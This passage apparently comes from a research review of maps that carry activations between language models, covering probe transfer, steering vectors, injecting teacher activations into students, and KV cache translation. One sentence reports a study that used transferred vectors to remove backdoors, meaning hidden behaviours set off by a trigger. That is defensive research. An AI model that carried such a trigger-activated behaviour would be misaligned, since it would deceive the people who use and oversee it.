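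A better test would use linear regression to predict the probe's score directly from the source activations. For a probe with hidden units, the regression would predict the inputs to those units instead. If the predictions are accurate, a linear map could have let the probe transfer, and the fitted map missed the relevant directions because they contribute so little squared error. If the predictions are poor even with plenty of data, the source doesn't linearly encode what the target's probe detects.

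Part of the loss may come from a difference in text rather than from the map. The target's probe was trained on reasoning that the target wrote, but the mapped activations apparently come from reasoning that the source wrote. Testing the probe on the target's true activations for the source's text would measure the effect of this difference. Some of the probes with accuracies near 50% might also score better on AUROC, as in the forum study.

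### Readable, steerable and usable

These experiments test maps against very different standards. A concept is *readable* through a map if a probe for it works on the mapped activations. This only requires the map to be accurate along the directions the probe uses, and a linear probe uses just one.

A direction is *steerable* if adding the mapped vector to the target model's activations changes its behaviour as intended. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* tests this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using mapped vectors to remove backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) and to make models refuse harmful requests. The losses in Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments suggest that transferring a steering vector is harder than transferring a probe. However, the target keeps its own activation, so the map has to supply only the change.

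A mapped state is *usable* if the target model can compute with it in place of its own state. The mapped state must have the right length and be accurate at every replaced token, along every direction that the later layers depend on. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) also defines similarity between models by whether a mapping preserves behaviour rather than by how well activations correlate. Usability is easier to achieve for a small part of a model. For example, the GPT-2 induction head whose output could be predicted from Qwen's activations writes to at most 64 dimensions, and the rest of the model was left intact.

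Each standard is stricter than the last, but a map that passes a stricter test can still fail an easier one for some concepts. A model may encode information that it never uses. A map could lose this information without affecting the model's computation, and a probe for it would then fail even though the model could still use the mapped state.

### Injecting activations into other models

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee had more success with maps that fitted much less well. They mapped activations from five "teacher" models into four smaller "students", using questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. They rescaled each mapped activation to the length of the student's own activation, then blended the two. The maps' R² was about 0.5 for questions about common falsehoods and 0.4 for arithmetic problems. The best settings corrected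 an average of about 25% of the wrong answers on each. R² had almost no correlation with the correction rate (−0.07).

These rates are probably too high. Each is the best result from 128 combinations of layers and blending weights, without subtracting the answers that a random vector would also have corrected. The student had answered all of these questions incorrectly, so any disturbance could only raise its score. The rates also exclude correct answers that the same intervention would make wrong.

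For arithmetic, a blending weight of 0.25 on the mapped activation was almost always best, and corrections fell to essentially zero at weights of 0.8 and above. For the questions about falsehoods, complete replacement was also often worse than a partial blend. This fits the Pythia result. A student can benefit from some of the teacher's mapped activation while keeping most of its own, but it usually can't continue from the mapped activation alone.

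Cárdenas Piepereit tested a small neural network as a nonlinear map between models from different developers. He first checked whether a mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same question than to its activations for 19 others. For three pairs of models, the maps succeeded 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. He then inserted the mapped activation at the last token of the prompt "Answer:", had the target model generate 25 tokens, and tested whether the text was closest to the original question.

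| Source → target | Mapped activation identifies the question | Generated text identifies the question | Text after inserting a wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The maps work about equally well for all three pairs by the first measure, but only one pair shows an effect on the generated text. That effect is uncertain because it comes from only seven successes in 30 trials. The trials were ten questions repeated three times each, so as few as three questions could have produced all seven successes. The corrected p-value of 0.047 assumes independent trials, so it is probably too low. Cárdenas Piepereit ran Phi-3 and Mistral with weights rounded to 4 bits. He also used a middle layer throughout, and another layer might have worked better for Mistral.

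The successful pair shows, at most, that a mapped activation can steer the receiving model. When Phi-3 received the mapped activation for a question about the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle. The activation moved the model towards mathematics but did not let it answer the question.

In his early tests, the first token also inflated the cosine between almost any two words to about 1.000, so he left that token out of later comparisons.

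### Training a map for its use

Zhang and Xin suggest training maps on how well the receiver performs with the mapped activations instead of on how closely they match its own. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) uses both approaches in turn to translate KV caches, the stored results that a model consults when it generates each new token. The first stage fits the maps directly and scores them by R². The second adjusts them until the receiver's predictions resemble those it makes from its own cache. Unlike squared error in the activations, the second stage's objective weights errors by their effect on the output.

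A map trained on a task may be more useful than one trained to match activations, but its success is weaker evidence that two models are alike. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two kinds of map. Training on the task tends to produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, because these can improve its performance. When that performance is used to measure similarity, a layer can appear more similar to a different layer of the same network than to itself. Maps trained to match activations did not have this problem.

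Nonlinear maps need similar caution. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that sufficiently complex maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm even when the network cannot do the task. A more flexible map can do more of the computation itself.
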